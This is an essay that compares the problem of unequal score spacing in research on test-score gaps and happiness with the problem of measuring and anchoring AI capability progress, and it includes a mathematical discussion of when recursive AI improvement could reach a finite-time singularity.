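In 2004 and 2006, the economists Roland Fryer and Steven Levitt reported that the test score gap between Black and white American children was modest at the start of kindergarten and widened sharply in the first years of school. *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3* (Bond and Lang, 2012) examined how much of that widening depended on the spacing of the scores.

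They give an example with four children and three skills that children learn in a fixed order. At first, the two Black children have zero and two skills, and the two white children have one and two. A year later, each child has learned one more. If every skill counts equally, the Black-white gap stays at about 0.6 standard deviations. If the second skill counts for almost nothing, the gap falls from 1.15 standard deviations to zero, and if only the second skill counts, it grows from zero to 1.15.

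Bond and Lang then searched for the order-preserving relabellings of real data that made the gap grow the most and the least. In one survey, the reading gap on the original scale grew from 0.25 standard deviations in kindergarten to 0.61 in third grade. One relabelling made it grow from 0.05 to 0.63, and another made it shrink from 0.24 to 0.06. In a second survey, the gap grew by 0.35 on the original scale and by between 0.05 and 0.64 after relabelling.

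In the first survey, the most extreme scales have long flat stretches between a few large jumps. Bond and Lang don't dismiss these scales, because early reading may consist of a few meaningful steps, such as recognising letters, recognising words and understanding a passage. They also found that on the second survey's original scale, the gap would have grown by about 0.1 standard deviations even if every child had kept the same rank, because of the scale's spacing alone. A frontier model's lead can grow in the same way when a new benchmark spaces the same models further apart.

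Test designers have long known about this. Bond and Lang quote the psychologist Thorndike, who warned in 1966 that unequal units usually do little harm in rough studies of whether two things are related, but matter much more for "something as fragile as a change score". A productivity residual is even more fragile because it is only part of such a change.

### Anchoring scores to later life

One remedy is anchoring, or tying a score to an outside quantity with real units. In *Estimating the Technology of Cognitive and Noncognitive Skill Formation*, Schennach, Heckman and Cunha (2007) start from the premise that any monotone transformation of a test score is equally valid. They therefore propose tying children's scores to their adult outcomes.

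Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7*, applied this remedy to the school gap. They replaced each test score with the average number of years of schooling that children with that score in that grade eventually completed. On the new scale, the gap no longer grew rapidly in the early grades. From kindergarten to seventh grade, it stayed at about 0.7 years of schooling in reading and close to one year in mathematics.

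That result depends on a correction for noise. If a test measured nothing but luck, children with high and low scores would complete the same amount of schooling on average, so the anchored gap would be zero. Tests in the early grades may be noisier than later ones. Without the correction, the anchored gap starts small and grows quickly, much as it does on the original scale. A similar error can occur when an accountant uses a regression to convert an AI index into hours. Noise in the index flattens the fitted line, so the conversion understates growth in hours.

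What happens after kindergarten can still matter even if the gap stays constant. Low kindergarten scores also predict worse schools and less support later, so the anchored score already includes the usual effect of those later events. An AI index anchored to revenue would likewise include the usual effects of marketing and distribution along with those of the model.

The choice of anchor also matters. Bond and Lang point out that a scale anchored to wages differs from one anchored to the logarithm of wages, and they call the choice essentially a welfare judgment. A raise from $20,000 to $30,000 is half as large as one from $80,000 to $100,000 in dollars, but almost twice as large in logarithms. Deciding whether to measure AI progress in hours or in doublings of hours involves the same choice.

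Some conclusions hold on every scale that keeps scores in the same order, so they need no anchor. In *The Income-Achievement Gap and Adult Outcome Inequality*, Nielsen (2016) compared teenagers from high- and low-income American households in surveys that began in 1979 and 1997. Standard methods, which rescale each group of test takers to the same average and spread, had found almost no change in the gap between them. But in reading, low-income students' scores had risen and high-income students' scores had fallen throughout their distributions, so the gap had narrowed on every order-preserving scale. In mathematics, the scores of the weakest low-income students had fallen, so the conclusion about the gap depended on how much weight those students received.

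Whether the gap between two AI developers is narrowing usually depends on the scale, because leaders and followers tend to improve together. The gap narrows on every scale only if the follower improves while the leader stands still or gets worse.

Nielsen used anchoring to estimate that the narrowing in reading was worth $50,000 to $130,000 in lifetime earnings. But researchers may have to wait 20 or 30 years to observe the outcome. For AI, any anchor that takes even a few years to observe would arrive several generations of models too late.

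Anchoring can also change the order of the scores. Nielsen (2019), in *Test Questions, Economic Outcomes, and Inequality*, linked individual test questions, instead of total scores, to later schooling and earnings. The new scales ranked students differently, and gaps by race, gender and household income were typically 0.1 to 0.5 standard deviations larger. The AI counterpart, weighting each benchmark task by what employers pay for such work, could also reorder the models.

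### Happiness and plausible scales

Economists who study happiness have had a similar dispute. Surveys typically offer answers such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy". In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) argued that such answers can hardly ever establish which of two groups is happier on average. They examined nine prominent areas of happiness research, and none met the conditions for a ranking that holds on every scale.

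The problem arises when one group's happiness varies more than the other's. Suppose happiness is normally distributed in both groups, with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 1 in the first, and mean 0.8 and standard deviation 1.5 in the second. The first group is happier on average. If true happiness is the exponential of these numbers, the averages become 4.5 and 6.9, and the second group is happier. The exponential gives most of the weight to the happiest people, and the second group has more of them.

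Kaiser and Vendrik replied in *How Threatening are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* that such reversals require people to answer the questions in an implausible way. *A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that researchers should ask how close happiness answers come to an interval scale, because a small departure may make no practical difference.

In an experiment reported in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) found that people's use of wellbeing scales departs only mildly from equal spacing. They also reanalysed 73 economics papers on wellbeing. About 60 percent of the results could change sign under some order-preserving relabelling of the scale, but only about 20 percent could do so under a relabelling as mild as the experiment suggested.

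The relative sizes of effects were much less reliable than their signs. Happiness researchers often calculate how much extra income would make up for being unemployed, which is a ratio of two effects. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that even mild relabellings could change this figure tenfold.

Growth accounting for AI is more vulnerable to a change of scale than most happiness research because it estimates relative sizes, such as the share of progress that came from compute, and not just the direction of change. The scales in use also differ more from one another, since task horizon in hours is roughly an exponential function of the Epoch index. Kaiser and Lepinteur could ask people how they use an answer scale, but there is no similar experiment to show which AI scale has equal spacing.

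### Four anchors for AI

Four of the AI measures already have anchors. Elo points correspond to odds of winning, time horizons to hours of human work, compute-equivalent gains to FLOP, and quality-adjusted prices to dollars. People who disagree about what capability is can still agree on what it means for the odds, hours, FLOP, or dollars to double.

However, they double at very different rates. From Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Fable 5.2, the Arena rating fell by one point, so the odds of winning a vote fell by about 0.6 percent. The Epoch index rose by 18 points between the same models. At the *Rosetta Stone* paper's conversion rates, that gain corresponds to a time horizon 16 times as long or 90 times as much effective compute. Both conversions extend a straight line well beyond its data, but even much smaller figures would differ greatly from the Arena result. The price of matching Opus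 4.6 changed at another rate, which depended partly on what competitors charged.

The rates differ because each anchor depends on something besides the model. Odds of winning depend on how well the judge can tell the contestants apart. Lewis imagines two job applicants, one 10 percent more productive than the other. An employer who can detect differences of 1 percent will nearly always hire the better one, while an employer who notices only differences of 50 percent will choose almost at random. The same two applicants are therefore much further apart in Elo with the first employer.

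An output measure based on hours depends on how quickly human working time rises with difficulty. One based on compute-equivalent gains depends on how much the reference method improves with scale, and one based on prices depends on what sellers can charge.

Prices show what an upgrade is worth to a customer, which may bear little relation to how much more the model can do. Lewis still considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI progress. People already know why a doubling of unemployment would matter, but a score of 300 on the Epoch index has no such obvious meaning.

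Lewis distinguishes two steps that a good measure has to get right. The first goes from the measurement to the quantity it measures, and the second goes from that quantity to what people care about. Both steps work well for sprinters, because a stopwatch gives the time over 100 metres and that time is nearly what people mean by speed. A stopwatch measures a footballer's running speed equally well, but a player who runs 10 percent faster isn't 10 percent better at football. For AI measures, anchors make the first step sound but leave the second uncertain.

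### Growth that reaches infinity

One claim about growth that doesn't depend on the choice of anchor is that capability would reach infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord examined whether this could happen with AI systems that build better successors. Ord expects something to stop the real process before then, but a model with a singularity can still describe part of the path.

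Let A be a measure of capability and B its logarithm. If A grows exponentially, B grows linearly. If A's growth rate grows exponentially, A grows faster than any exponential, while B grows exponentially. Whether progress is exponential or faster therefore depends on the measure.

A singularity in A is also a singularity in B. Suppose A doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. These times add up to 24 months, so A passes every finite level before month 24. B gains only 0.69 each time A doubles, but A doubles infinitely many times before month 24, so B also passes every finite level by then. Ord calls two measures "similar" if whenever one grows without bound, the other does too, which means that if one reaches infinity, the other reaches it at the same time.

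The general condition uses the speed of progress at each level. If A rises at a rate f(A) that is always positive, the time it takes to climb from a starting level A₀ to infinity is

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

A singularity occurs if this total time is finite. It is infinite for f(A) = A, which gives exponential growth, and also for f(A) = A ln A, even though growth is then faster than exponential. It is finite for f(A) = A². Relabelling A leaves the total unchanged, because dA/f(A) is the time taken by a small increase in A, and that time is the same whatever labels are used.

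Ord's more realistic version treats improvements as separate rounds, in which each AI system helps build the next. A singularity then requires the rounds to shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. The gains per round can shrink, as long as their sum grows without limit. If a round can never take less than, say, a week, there is no singularity on any measure that gives each model a finite score.

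The result doesn't carry over to measures with an upper limit. If the average time between a system's mistakes goes to infinity, its accuracy reaches 100 percent. Similarly, an infinite METR time horizon would mean that a system is perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in METR's suite, however long they are. Such a system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and another system might solve harder problems with less compute.

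This result is of little use to growth accountants because it describes what happens as capability increases without limit, while their data cover only a finite range of models.

### Whether capability has a unit

Ord leaves open whether any one measure of intelligence is the natural one. Lewis is more sceptical and compares AI measures to a funhouse mirror, crediting the image to Vaintrob. The mirror stretches some parts of a body and squeezes others but keeps the head above the feet. Similarly, a benchmark may rank models correctly but distort the distances between them.

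A model that solves 60 more questions on a 300-question mathematics test may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one technique that solves 60 similar questions. The score rises by 20 percentage points either way. Adding more benchmarks helps only if they distort the measurement in different ways.

Lewis argues that using hours or dollars doesn't solve this problem with benchmarks. Hours and dollars are real units, but they measure something related to capability rather than capability itself. Reaction time, for example, is measurable in milliseconds and weakly related to human intelligence, but nobody thinks that reacting twice as fast makes a person twice as intelligent.

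Lewis also cites a puzzle about item response theory raised by Joel Michell, a critic of psychological measurement. If every question had a sharp threshold, so that models above it always succeeded and models below it always failed, the results would rank the models but contain no information about the distances between them. In ordinary results, those distances come from models sometimes failing questions they can usually answer. It seems odd that making questions perfectly sharp should remove a scale's spacing. Lewis suggests that sharper questions may not be better measurements, because a success rate of 70 percent contains more information than a simple pass. This answer works only if the variation comes from the model's ability and not from noise in the test.

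Lewis accepts that some scales are worse than others. Measuring the happiness of a childhood by the price of the birthday presents would be wrong, even though happiness has no agreed unit. People can also compare some gaps without measuring them. Most would agree that the level of democracy in the United States is much closer to Iceland's than to North Korea's. Similar judgements about AI models could rule out some scales, but people's impressions of AI progress differ much more.

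The history of temperature offers some hope. Early thermometers gave different readings because mercury and alcohol don't expand at the same rate at every temperature, and physicists had to refine both theory and instruments for a long time before they had a scale that didn't depend on the liquid. Lewis suggests that the regular relationship between compute and pretraining loss might be the beginning of a similar theory for AI. But the thermometer readings differed only slightly, whereas one AI measure can be an exponential function of another. AI researchers also have few fixed points like the freezing and boiling points that thermometer makers could use to check their instruments.
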